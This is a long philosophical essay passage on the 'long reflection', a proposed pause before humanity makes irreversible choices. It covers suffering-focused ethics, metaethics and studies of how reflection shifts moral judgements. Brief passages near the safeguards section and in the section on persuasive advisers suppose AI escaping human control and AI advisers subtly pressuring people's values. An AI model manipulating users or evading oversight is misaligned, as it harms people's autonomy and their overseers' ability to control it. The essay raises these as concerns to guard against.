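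Later people may also learn something that changes the calculation, such as that the universe already contains a great deal of suffering they could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about at 20%, and suppose that later people will spend 40 times as much on aims we would approve of as on the opposite aims. On those figures, which they call wild guesses, settling space would prevent about twice as much harm as it created, even from a suffering-focused perspective. If that ratio were ten to one, settling space would create about twice as much harm as it prevented.

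Lastly, people's conclusions may indicate how good the future will be. If most people come to value vast, happy civilisations after long reflection, the future will probably be better by that view's standards than it looks now, presumably because so many people will be working towards it. This helps someone who is undecided between the two views, but does little for someone who is sure that happiness can't make up for agony.

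### From survival to an actual pause

Another commenter objected that the title of *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* could lead readers to think that keeping options open never works, though the argument it criticises is only about preventing extinction. The objection is fair, and it matters a good deal for a long reflection. Preventing a deadly pandemic makes all three futures possible, including the two in which nobody reflects, whereas bringing about a pause may change which of the three happens.

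A pause can also restrain people who would never use the option. Settlers who are indifferent to suffering may still stay home if a treaty forbids them to launch and inspectors watch the launch sites. This restraint lasts only as long as the treaty. If the settlers leave after 10,000 years and behave as they would have at the start, the pause will have prevented almost nothing, because a delay of that length hardly affects how much of space they can reach.

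A pause therefore prevents much suffering only if it changes who is in charge or how they behave. If it turned a tenth of the indifferent futures in the table into careful ones, it would remove about 40 units of suffering, nearly five times as much as the option does. But if the authority that enforced the pause also made the hostile future one percentage point more likely, at the expense of the indifferent one, that would add about 90 units. So for a suffering-focused view, Hanson's worry about a world government may matter more than any suffering the pause prolongs.

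A pause could also easily get too much credit for a good outcome. A world that managed to put off irreversible choices for thousands of years would probably have had many careful people from the beginning. They would be part of the reason things went well, and they might have avoided the worst futures without a pause. Since a pause is easiest to bring about in the worlds that need it least, Gloor's objection to the extinction argument applies here in a weaker form.

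The same point affects the rule that a pause is worth having if C is less than r times Q. The woman can't use her average chance of being heeded as r, because being heeded matters most in the futures with the most suffering. In the table, her average chance is 45%, but weighting each future by its expected suffering reduces it to 0.6%.

Even a 0.6% chance may be enough, since she needed only a one in 100,000 chance in the earlier example, where the worst future contained a billion units of suffering. So these criticisms give her little reason to oppose a real pause, provided that it doesn't make a hostile future more likely, but they give her a strong reason not to rely on one. Gloor thinks we may be better placed to prevent the worst futures now than later, partly because it may be too late by then, and Vinding's case for time-sensitive work supports the same conclusion.

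### Safeguards

Timing matters most for the problem of distance. If the pause begins before the first settlers leave, everyone who needs to hear the results will still be within easy reach, but a century afterwards some of the people who most need to hear them may already be beyond anyone's control.

Gloor recommends AI systems that people can still correct, and he thinks early designs should not try to contain a complete account of human values. He worries that their makers might fix a definition of suffering that left out, for example, simple digital minds resembling insects, and that people who later decided these minds mattered would be unable to change it. One approach he likes is to begin with limited systems that keep the peace and give everyone more time to think. This is close to a reflection-first plan, although Gloor criticises the option argument.

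DiGiovanni suggests promoting norms against risking immense suffering, along with stable political institutions that encourage compromise. Such norms could protect the woman even if she lost the argument about what is valuable. The deliberators might want their trillion happy people but agree that nobody may found a settlement without a reliable way to find and help anyone living in misery. Gloor expects people with almost any moral view to welcome solutions that remove suffering and leave the happiness intact. In his near-paradise, this would mean helping the ten billion without giving up the other 990 billion.

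The norm wouldn't be neutral, since people who believe in harsh retribution would object to it. It would also restrict the deliberators before they had finished deliberating. Ord proposes making the commitment to avoid existential catastrophe very hard but not impossible to overturn. Treating this norm the same way would ease that restriction but leave her with less protection.

Norms won't do much to protect suffering-focused views if the people in charge don't care about norms. In that case, people who hold these views need safeguards that don't depend on goodwill. DiGiovanni suggests that it may be easier to prevent AI from causing s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) than to ensure that it never wants to take power from humans. If so, research on making AI cause less suffering even if it escapes human control could do more for their goals than a promise that wiser people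 will listen to them.

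## Whether moral reflection has answers to find

If someone is content with what humanity would do anyway, a pause is worthwhile only if reflection improves the decision. The sister in the earlier example gained nothing from reflection that gave the right answer only 60% of the time. But a "right answer" requires something for people to be right about. Biologists who study a forest before it is logged have a fact to discover, since its plants either contain a useful drug or they don't. It is much less obvious what philosophers would find out in 10,000 years of debate about what is good.

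Metaethics is the philosophical study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. Its main positions imply different things about what a pause could achieve, and so about who has a reason to wait.

### If there are moral truths

Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes. On this view, if slavery is wrong, it was already wrong in ancient Athens, when hardly anybody objected to it. Humanity could discover through reflection that it was about to make a mistake. People who want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, have a reason to wait if they aren't sure what that is.

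Many people may not want to find out what is morally best. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, distinguishes wanting to do what is best from wanting a particular thing that one happens to think is best. For example, a man who campaigns against poverty may have no interest in finding out whether another cause matters more, because he would go on campaigning against poverty even if it did.

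Realism also doesn't guarantee that people can find the truth. Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, considers the kind of realism on which moral truths are not part of the natural world and have no effect on it, so they did not influence how evolution shaped our moral instincts. He thinks evolution probably still gave people some correct beliefs, since morality seems to be related to cooperation and care for others. But it also favoured nepotism over global justice, so people begin moral reflection with a mixture of true and false beliefs.

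Philosophers such as Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon trusted reflection to separate true moral beliefs from false ones. People reflect by comparing their principles with their judgements about particular cases and giving up whatever fits worst. Hayward objects that this makes beliefs more coherent, but nobody has shown that the moral truth is coherent. There may be a reason to do as much good as possible and also a reason not to lie, even though these conflict whenever a lie would do good. A philosopher who gives up one of them to make her theory coherent may be giving up a true belief. A fundamentalist who ranks God's revealed will above kindness could also make his beliefs coherent by rejecting kindness wherever scripture forbids it.

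If Hayward is right, 10,000 years of debate might produce a consistent theory that is no closer to the truth than what people believe now. His argument casts less doubt on the factual part of reflection. People could still find out how a digital mind works or what settling a planet does to the animals on it, and correct moral judgements that rested on mistakes about such things. He also grants that coherent moral outlooks are useful, because people can explain them to one another and coordinate around them. That is a good reason for a society to reflect, but it differs from the one MacAskill gave when he compared us to Aristotle.

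Even if people found the moral truth, they might not act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the correct moral view, if there is one, would strike most people as weird and even alien. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may prefer not to learn truths that would require large sacrifices, much as some people avoid lectures about charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth without changing what they do. So realism could make Q, the value of learning, very large while leaving r, the chance that people heed what they learn, quite small.

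### If the right values are the ones people would reach

Idealizing subjectivists think that what is valuable for a person depends on her idealized values, the ones she would hold after reflecting under very good conditions. They don't believe in moral truths that are independent of everyone's attitudes, but on their view a person can still be wrong, because her current values may differ from her idealized ones. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives the example of Alfred, who wants to make his new puppy happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way.

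On this view, anyone who expects reflection to change her mind has a reason to reflect before making a choice she can't undo. But she would discover only what she herself would value after reflecting. The father whose daughter is ill and a total utilitarian could both find their idealized values and still disagree as much as before. Neither would then have much reason to let the other's reflection settle what humanity does.

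Lukas Gloor describes how such reflection might work in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in his series on moral anti-realism. A reflection procedure has two parts, an environment and a strategy. His favourite environment is a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser that tries to be neutral about values. A visitor could talk to simulated philosophers, or run copies of her younger self to see what she would have believed if she had read the same books in a different order. At the end, she would give the adviser a precise statement of her values.

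Her strategy is how she uses all this. With an open-minded strategy, she learns as much as she can and puts off forming convictions, while with a conservative one she protects some of the convictions she brought with her. Most people fall somewhere in between, and Gloor thinks both extremes are a bad idea for nearly everyone. Even an open-minded strategy eventually has to become more conservative to produce an answer.

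He doubts that idealized values are simply there for people to discover. Suppose a woman goes through the procedure twice. The first time, she begins with arguments about how terrible agony is, becomes attached to them, and judges everything she reads later by how well it fits. The second time, she begins with arguments for creating happy lives. She comes out of one run with a suffering-focused view and out of the other as a total utilitarian, without having made a mistake in either. In Gloor's terms, her values are under-defined, because nothing about her beliefs or psychology identifies one set of values as hers. (The setting may also bias the result, but values can be under-defined even if it doesn't.)

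This often makes no practical difference. If she would want to close factory farms after either run of reflection, she doesn't need to know which run to trust. But the two versions of her would disagree about whether to fill the galaxy with people, and a pause is supposed to improve decisions like that.

Gloor gives two reasons why an open-minded strategy isn't automatically best. First, to set up a reflection procedure, a person has to decide whom to take with her, whether to enhance her mind and when to stop. If she can make those judgements before reflecting, she may be able to form some moral convictions beforehand too. Second, her intuitions about morality may be more reliable than her intuitions about the procedure, because she has a lifetime's experience of kindness and cruelty but none of designing simulated lives.

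He thinks people should defer to later reflection if they feel unsure after trying to form a view, or suspect that they have badly misunderstood the options. The fact that other people have different intuitions is a poor reason to defer. Someone may reasonably form convictions early if she understands the rival views well and can't help being convinced, or if she fears losing values that matter to her during a long and strange process.

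A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could safely form moral convictions while confused about something as basic as consciousness, since better arguments might come along later. Gloor answered that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, so it doesn't require blocking out new arguments. He agreed to defer on consciousness, which didn't seem urgent to him. But he said people have to decide now whether to live for themselves or for others, and he doubted that future technology would make this much easier. The distinction is sensible, though people will disagree about which questions are urgent. Someone who suspects that insects suffer, for example, may think the question of consciousness is extremely urgent.

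### Deciding which process to trust

Carlsmith had been inclined to accept idealizing subjectivism, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world made of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and says it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. The example leaves open whether galaxy Joe has noticed something precious or has become a stranger with odd tastes.

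To answer, Carlsmith needs to know which processes improve his values and which merely change them. Suppose a certain novel turns altruists into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes.

He considers three ways to pick the right process, and finds problems with all of them:

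- **Use a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, such as full information.** Knowing every fact still wouldn't tell people what to want for its own sake, and the order in which they learned the facts might affect where they ended up.
- **Use the process a person favours now.** She may be torn between several, and her current preferences about processes would become the only ones she could never criticise.
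- **Use the process she would favour after idealization.** This is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. It is also too easy to satisfy, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of him thought for a thousand years and another ten reviewed each step of their reasoning, he could still ask for a hundred copies, or for a further review of the reviewers. At some point he has to stop adding checks and trust something. He concludes that you can't forever try to imitate an imagined future self and "must actively create yourself, often in the here and now".

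Carlsmith allows that the problem might be smaller in practice, because many different processes might lead to similar conclusions, and few of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as possible. Reflection is also still useful in many ways if his argument is right. For example, Alfred is better off knowing that his puppy is a robot, whatever the source of his values.

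But the argument makes it harder to present a pause as a way to avoid choosing. A society that pauses to reflect still has to decide which kind of thinking to trust and when it has done enough. People also tend to approve of whatever formed their values, so those who have lived through the pause may be the least likely to notice if it went wrong.

### If there is no privileged end point

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes. Some philosophers count idealizing subjectivism as anti-realism, while others call it a weak form of realism. If Carlsmith is right, an anti-realist also can't assume that one end point of reflection has authority over her. Reflection could still correct her factual mistakes, expose contradictions and show her options she hadn't thought of. But she might still be left with several defensible moral views and no grounds for calling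 any one of them correct.

Gloor compares the options to mountains behind fog. If the fog lifts and everyone sees the same single mountain, moral realism is true. If there are several mountains, people will have to pick one or remain undecided. He thinks a person can commit to one while admitting that others are just as defensible, as an athlete can train for marathons without thinking that sprinters have misunderstood fitness.

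Someone who is mostly unsure which moral views are defensible has good reason to pause irreversible choices. So does someone who sees several defensible views but would find it arbitrary to choose among them, since she has little to lose by waiting. Someone who sees those views clearly and has already committed herself to one would give something up by waiting.

Some people would wait anyway, on the chance that realism is true, because they think little matters if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives realism a 10% chance. If it is true, waiting is worth 100 to her. If it is false, waiting sets back what she cares about by 20. On average, waiting is worth (0.1 × 100) − (0.9 × 20) = 10 − 18 = −8, so she should act now. If she thought her convictions had no value without realism, she would leave out the 18 and wait. Gloor argues that she should count it, because she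 wants to help people because of what happens to them, and that matters to her just as much if realism is false.

Gloor had earlier discussed with another forum user whether a confident anti-realist should want a long reflection. He thought there were strong arguments for reflection even if realism was certainly false. The other user agreed that these arguments would apply to most people, but perhaps not everyone. People who take the possibility of realism seriously should almost always favour a long reflection, as long as they care about the distant future and aren't certain of a detailed moral theory. Confident anti-realists have reason to favour one only if their own values recommend it. Gloor added that on some moral views the most important time to create value probably comes before any long reflection. The other user accepted this, and said it might be right to stop reflecting after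 a few centuries even if several more millennia would make people slightly more certain.

This is a large concession, because the user leaned towards longtermism and wanted a long reflection, yet was willing to give up most of MacAskill's 10,000 years out of respect for views that nobody had shown to be correct. The condition about a person's own values also matters for neutrality. If anti-realism is true, advocates can't tell everyone that waiting will bring them closer to the truth. They have to show people who hold each view that the pause would serve what those people already care about.

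### Whether informed people would agree

If people agreed after reflecting, it would matter much less which of them made the final decision. In an interview quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill said he hoped that, if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. In the same interview, he looked for a goal that "all sorts of different value systems will agree is good".

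There is some evidence for this hope. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom. Many disputes that look moral are about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and better information could settle them. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have also moved in the same direction in many countries. Superintelligent advisers might speed this up by pointing out errors that people would immediately recognise.

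But by 2025 MacAskill had become much more doubtful, and he and Moorhouse argue in an essay that widespread agreement is unlikely even under fairly good conditions. People agree about health partly because it helps with nearly everything else. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants will both support hospitals. But given enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which nobody wants anything in particular, which the second would consider almost worthless.

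People also conform because they would be worse off if they didn't. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that much of the modern world's moral agreement may have similar causes, or may have arisen because liberal values suited industrial economies. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect agreement to keep growing once those conditions change.

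They add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set off from the same place in directions that differ by five degrees will be less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. This is a good warning against relying on present agreement. But it doesn't show that people will drift apart, because walkers who are heading for the same summit can start far apart and still meet. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether moral views have a common summit.

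If moral reflection has no shared truth to find, small differences could prevent agreement. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and what kind of mind is best at having them. On Forethought's account, a near-best future is such a narrow target that each could think the other's ideal would waste most of the galaxy.

Humanity could still gain from a pause without agreeing on an ideal future. People who can't agree on the best kind of pleasure may well agree that nobody should found a slave-owning empire. Agreeing to rule out such futures is much easier than agreeing on an ideal one, and it would prevent some of the worst outcomes. It wouldn't satisfy everyone who cares most about suffering, since some people would still accept Gloor's near-paradise with its miserable minority. If such disagreements outlasted the pause,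 people would have to compromise or let the more powerful side decide.

### Goods that cannot all be had together

Felix Stocker gives a different reason to doubt that there is one answer in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine goods can be incompatible. Stocker's example is the conflict between the classical and Christian ideals. Both contain things that are plainly good, but in two thousand years nobody has built a state on the classical ideal without violating Christian morality. Even within the classical world, no city could have fully combined the broad political participation of Athens with the disciplined common life of Sparta.

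People with different values might still agree on something basic, such as treating others as they would want to be treated themselves. Stocker thinks this falls far short of what a long reflection needs, because humanity still wouldn't know which society was best. If Berlin was right, there may be several good ways to live, and thinking for longer would never show that one of them is best. Stocker concludes that the long reflection is pointless.

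That conclusion is too strong. Learning that there are several genuine goods would be valuable if humanity was about to lock in only one of them. People would then know to leave room for both Athens and Sparta, which would be much easier for a civilisation spread over many planets than for a single city. Berlin's argument counts mostly against waiting until somebody identifies the best society. It also doesn't help with conflicts that extra space can't resolve. Sparta relied on the forced labour of a subject population, the helots, and someone who thinks this was an outrage would object just as much if it happened on another planet.

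### People who already have an answer

Some people don't accept that reflection should decide what is good. A religious believer may hold that God has already revealed it. A member of a traditional community may think its customs contain more wisdom than any individual could work out by argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that many people would accept the results of reflection only if it left certain starting beliefs unchanged, just as politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook. Such people could still learn how best to apply their principles, but they wouldn't expect to learn that the principles were false.

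The usual argument for a pause, that humanity may be badly wrong about morality, won't persuade people who believe in revelation. To accept it, they would have to treat revelation as one hypothesis among others. If this were the only reason for a pause, the plan would lack neutrality of justification, because it would assume that their view of moral knowledge was mistaken.

Advocates can also tell her that a pause stops anyone from locking in a rival view. She can accept this reason without doubting her faith. Whether she gains depends on what she expects to happen during and after the pause.

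Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small religious community has a 20% chance of keeping its way of life if humanity makes its irreversible choices now. If the community survives a pause, it has a 50% chance of being part of a settlement that tolerates minorities. If its chance of surviving the pause is 70%, its overall chance is 35%, so the pause helps. But if centuries of public debate would probably draw its young people away, leaving it only a 30% chance of surviving, its overall chance falls to 15%. A powerful church that had a 60% chance of getting its way now would lose from the pause in both cases.

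The reply therefore works best for groups that are weak today and expect to hold on to their members. It also gives the believer a reason to support a truce, in which nobody imposes a final answer, but no reason to accept whatever the debaters eventually conclude. If their conclusion goes against her faith, she will want the truce to continue.

Someone who is certain that torture is wrong may have an open mind about almost everything else, including which creatures can suffer. But she is more confident that torturing a child for fun is wrong than she could be in any philosophical argument. If people reflected for 10,000 years and came to approve of it, she would conclude that the reflection had failed.

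She too gains if a pause prevents a cruel regime from becoming permanent. But the pause also gives people 10,000 years to talk themselves into something monstrous, so she might prefer to settle the prohibition before it begins. In effect, she wants humanity to adopt what Gloor would call a moderately conservative strategy, which stays open-minded about many things but not about the prohibition.

Advocates could agree to that, but other people would then ask for the same treatment. The believer might want a permanent ban on blasphemy and be equally certain that it is right. Advocates can't distinguish the two requests by how confident each person feels. They could point out that people of almost every moral outlook can live with a ban on torture, whereas a ban on blasphemy would stop many of them from saying what they believe and make it very hard to find out whether the ban was a mistake.

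## How the conditions of reflection affect which values win

Lukas Gloor argues that where people reflect, who they reflect with and what help they get could change what they end up valuing. If he is right, the organisers of a pause could favour some moral views without meaning to, even if everyone agreed on what to leave open during it.

### What would be different about thinking during a pause

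Gloor thinks people have overlooked that nothing urgent would be happening nearby during a pause. Many altruists commit to a cause out of something like desperation about the state of the world. For example, a student who visits a pig farm may come home determined to spend her life closing such farms. If she had been born in the third century of a pause, after the last farm had closed, she might have read about them the way we read about medieval famines, felt sorry, and gone back to her other interests.

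Gloor says this is neither good nor bad in itself, but it might not affect all views equally. Many people probably come to hold suffering-focused views through experiences like the student's, so these views may lose more support than one whose appeal lies in a splendid future. The more fully humanity deals with its worst problems before the reflection begins, as MacAskill supposes it might, the fewer people will have first-hand experience of severe suffering when they decide how much of it a large civilisation may contain. But someone who has just left a pig farm may be too upset to weigh other considerations fairly.

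The company people keep while reflecting can also affect which values they adopt. A woman who reflected alone for years might become lonely and bored. If she brought friends, she might adopt their views out of sympathy or to impress them. For example, if everyone she eats dinner with treats concern for insects as a sign of intellectual seriousness, she may come to share that concern without ever hearing a good argument for it.

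Some of this status-seeking might fade if people no longer had to compete for jobs and money. But Gloor warned in his reply to Larks that they might also adopt values they could never live by. For example, a man might conclude that he should care about strangers' children as much as his own. In ordinary life he would soon find out whether he could live like that, but if every child already had plenty, he could hold the view for centuries without testing it.

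The order in which people hear arguments could affect a whole society as well as one person. If every school taught the case for creating happy lives at fourteen and the case against it at eighteen, everyone would have known the first case for four years before hearing the second. Advisers can't be completely neutral either, because giving advice about philosophy requires some opinion on how to do philosophy. For example, an adviser who is asked about insects may lead people to a different conclusion by starting with insects' nervous systems than by starting with a thought experiment.

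Reflection could also go wrong more dramatically. Gloor imagines people who ask for a simulation to compare kinds of pleasure, then stay in it for centuries. Others might find reflection so disturbing that they lock in some set of values just to end it.

### No single process called reflection

Matthew Barnett's more basic complaint is that people praise "reflection" without agreeing on what it means. He favours learning facts and comparing two outcomes in detail before choosing one. He is much more sceptical of reflecting on broader questions, such as whether we really value happiness, because he sees no standard way to answer them and thinks somebody must eventually make an arbitrary choice about how to proceed.

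Suppose one country spends a century reflecting through economics, brain science and public debate, while another spends it on silent meditation and caring for the dying. They would probably reach different opinions about settling space. People who agree only to reflect first therefore don't know what they are agreeing to. And if the two countries did disagree, humanity would face Carlsmith's problem of deciding which process to trust.

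### Order and wording

Researchers have tested some of these effects on a very small scale. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral puzzles in different orders. The order changed answers by similar amounts in all three groups. Schwitzgebel (2011) wrote in a blog post about the results, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, that the effects were if anything slightly larger among the philosophers, including those with doctorates in ethics.

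The two researchers then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one puzzle, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by flipping a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In two other versions, saving the five requires pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar or dropping a person onto the track through a trapdoor.

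Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Those who read about the switch first rated it 3.2 on average, or slightly good, while those who had just read about the hiker or the trapdoor rated it 4.2, or slightly bad. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions in psychology.

The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The researchers also did not find a smaller effect among philosophers who claimed expertise on these puzzles.

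When the switch came first, 46% of participants gave the same rating to flipping it and opening the trapdoor, compared with 70% when the trapdoor came first. The order would therefore have changed the result of a majority vote on whether the two acts are morally equivalent.

Wording mattered even more. In one puzzle, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and another has a one in four chance of saving everybody. In puzzles of this kind, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of lives saved, but 79% chose it when the same options were worded in terms of deaths. Organisers of a pause could likewise describe it as saving people from a terrible future or as letting patients die today.

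*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says later research has confirmed the order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention an experiment in which the smell of disinfectant affected philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's, though in a different direction.

General principles may be steadier than reactions to single cases. In the 2012 study, order also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means of saving others as worse than harming them as a side effect. 62% accepted it in one order and 46% in the other. In the larger study the figures were 59% and 62%, too close to count as a difference. This is encouraging, since people would presumably rely on principles when deciding what to do with other galaxies. But philosophers' opinions on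 another principle, about harming people face to face, still depended on whether they had read about the hiker or the trapdoor.

A society could cancel out some of these effects by presenting the arguments to different people in different orders. But its members would first have to notice that the order mattered, which may be hard if they have all had the same education.

### Which way careful thought moves people

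Order effects make moral judgement less reliable, but they don't necessarily favour any particular view. A pause would be less neutral if thinking harder tended to move everyone in the same direction.

There is a hint of this in the boxcar study, where 54% of people with no special instructions rated the two acts they read about alike, compared with 39% of those who had to reflect. A classical utilitarian would rate the acts alike, because each kills one person and saves five, so on this point reflection moved people away from that view.

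Another experiment moved people towards it. In a study from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), 461 Americans compared two civilisations on a happiness scale from −100 to +100. The first always had 1,000 people, all at +100 for half the participants and all at −100 for the other half. The second had far more people at a less extreme level. The researchers told some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think long and hard.

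The table gives the average answers. A 1 means that the participant firmly preferred the civilisation with the better average, and a 7 means that they firmly preferred the one with the better total.

| Second civilisation | Happy, gut reaction | Happy, after reflection | Unhappy, gut reaction | Unhappy, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
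| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

Reflection moved the answers slightly towards totals in every row, but the instructions accounted for only about 2% of the variation between people. Even after reflection, participants on average preferred 1,000 blissful people to a billion who were half as happy, which a total utilitarian would find absurd.

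The shift was about the same size for happy and unhappy populations, so reflection didn't simply favour happiness over suffering. Someone who wants as little total suffering as possible should welcome the shift, because people who reflected gave more weight to the number of victims. But someone who agrees with Richard Ryder that the worst-off individual always comes first should not welcome it, because they would prefer 100,000 people at −70 to 1,000 at −100, and reflection moved people away from that answer. The experiment didn't ask anyone to weigh one person's happiness against another's agony, the question that most divides suffering-focused views from their rivals.

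*Population ethical intuitions* found that people's preference for better totals became stronger when they reflected. Caviola and colleagues suggest that this is because comparing averages takes only a glance at two numbers, while comparing totals also takes a multiplication, which people in a hurry may skip. In an earlier study in the series, only 47% of participants recognised that 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 people at 40 have the same total. People's gut reactions could also lead them to very strange judgements, such as that adding suffering people to an already miserable world improved it, as long as the newcomers were slightly less miserable than average.

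These results need checking. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two experts to evaluate the work. David Reinstein reports that one wondered whether participants were expressing moral intuitions or answering more or less at random within a utilitarian framework they might not accept. Some of the studies excluded participants who rejected their premises, so the results may leave out people who think about value in other ways. Reinstein also searched for follow-up studies and found none.

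### People who reflect more

Researchers can compare people who tend to reflect with people who don't, instead of telling people to reflect. In a common test of this tendency, people work out the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many immediately think of 10 cents, but a little checking shows that the answer is 5 cents.

Byrd's *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* reviews what scores on such tests predict. People with more training in philosophy tend to score higher. High scorers have been more likely to be atheists or agnostics and to hold liberal political opinions. Some studies linked high scores to judging acts by their consequences, but others also found a link to obeying moral rules. Several of these findings have failed to replicate, and the one about religion holds only in some countries.

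The result about religion ought to worry a believer deciding whether to support a pause, because if reflection weakens faith, her community will have more trouble keeping its young people. But the correlation doesn't show that reflection weakens faith, since people who grow up without religion may also get more practice at puzzles. Byrd reports that experiments designed to make people reflect more have mostly had weak effects on their philosophical opinions, and sometimes the opposite effect from the one the correlations suggested.

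Reflective people are also better at spotting fake news and rejecting conspiracy theories. Byrd argues that this doesn't establish that their philosophical opinions are better, because nobody has shown how avoiding a mistake on the bat-and-ball problem improves someone's views about God or the good. Some philosophers think belief in God can be justified without any reflection, so they would see the test as irrelevant.

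### A class on eating meat

The evidence so far concerns what people say. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) also examined what people do. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes in California into two groups. One read an article against eating meat, and the other read an article in favour of giving to charity. Each group could watch a related video and then had a 50-minute discussion.

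In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other.

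Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in what students bought. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat bad, but they report eating it about as often. The result is therefore encouraging for anyone who hopes humanity will act on what it concludes during a pause, although the difference in opinions was still larger than the difference in purchases.

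The study is much weaker evidence of where open-minded reflection leads. The students read only one side of the argument about eating meat, and the optional video showed footage of factory farms. The discussion leaders presented both sides, but every leader in the meat group was a vegetarian who knew what the study was testing. The researchers say they can't tell which part of the teaching made the difference. They chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they expected good reflection to push students in that direction. Nobody could rely on such agreement to choose the readings for a question such as how to use other galaxies.

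In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the three researchers had 730 students in three classes read the same article and discuss it, and showed half of them a film with factory-farm footage. Students again ate less meat after the lesson. In a separate 2020 study, Jalil and colleagues had also found that students bought less meat after learning about the ethics of eating it. So the effect is probably real, but a lesson in favour of one conclusion can't show what students would have concluded without it.

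### Advisers who are good at persuading

During a pause, many people would probably ask AI systems for help with moral questions. Gloor worries that even the adviser in his mansion might subtly pressure people, especially if it wrongly believed it understood their values better than they did.

AI systems can already be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

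Persuasion and reflection have different aims. A canvasser succeeds when a donor gives money, even if the donor doesn't understand the charity or would have preferred another one. Reflection is supposed to leave her with values she still accepts after hearing the best objections to them. A very persuasive adviser might help her do this by explaining difficult arguments clearly. But it could use the same skill to talk her into a view she would have rejected if someone equally persuasive had presented the other side.

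Gloor gives an example of how this could happen without lies. He imagines a sweet so delicious that many people who tasted it would abandon everything else they valued to get more. They might feel they had discovered a new morality, while everyone else could see that something had gone wrong. An adviser that searched for the arguments most people find convincing might find arguments with the same effect.

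Advisers' biases affect the outcome more when there are fewer advisers. If ten billion people each talk to different friends, the friends' biases will partly cancel out. If they all consult copies of one AI system that nudges one person in a hundred towards the same view, that view gains 100 million supporters.

### Bias or evidence

Suppose that after centuries of reflection most people care more about total happiness than they did at the start. A total utilitarian will say that they have learned something, while her opponents may say that the process favoured people who like quantitative reasoning. Measuring the size of the shift would not be enough to settle the disagreement.

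Researchers can look for bias in moral reflection by changing something that shouldn't matter. On almost any moral view, it makes no difference which puzzle someone reads first, so answers that depend on the order show bias. Researchers could test the lesson on meat in a similar way by giving half the students an equally good defence of eating meat, and discussion leaders who eat it. If each group moved towards the view in its article, the classes would mainly be persuading students of whatever they were assigned. If both groups bought less meat, the arguments against it would explain more of the change.

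Knowing why people changed their minds would also help. 100,000 people at a happiness level of 70 have 70 times as much total happiness as 1,000 people at 100. If a participant changed her answer because she had overlooked this, her second answer is more trustworthy than her first. But noticing the total doesn't prove that the total is what matters. Telling people to think hard about a page of numbers may also suggest to them that they ought to multiply.

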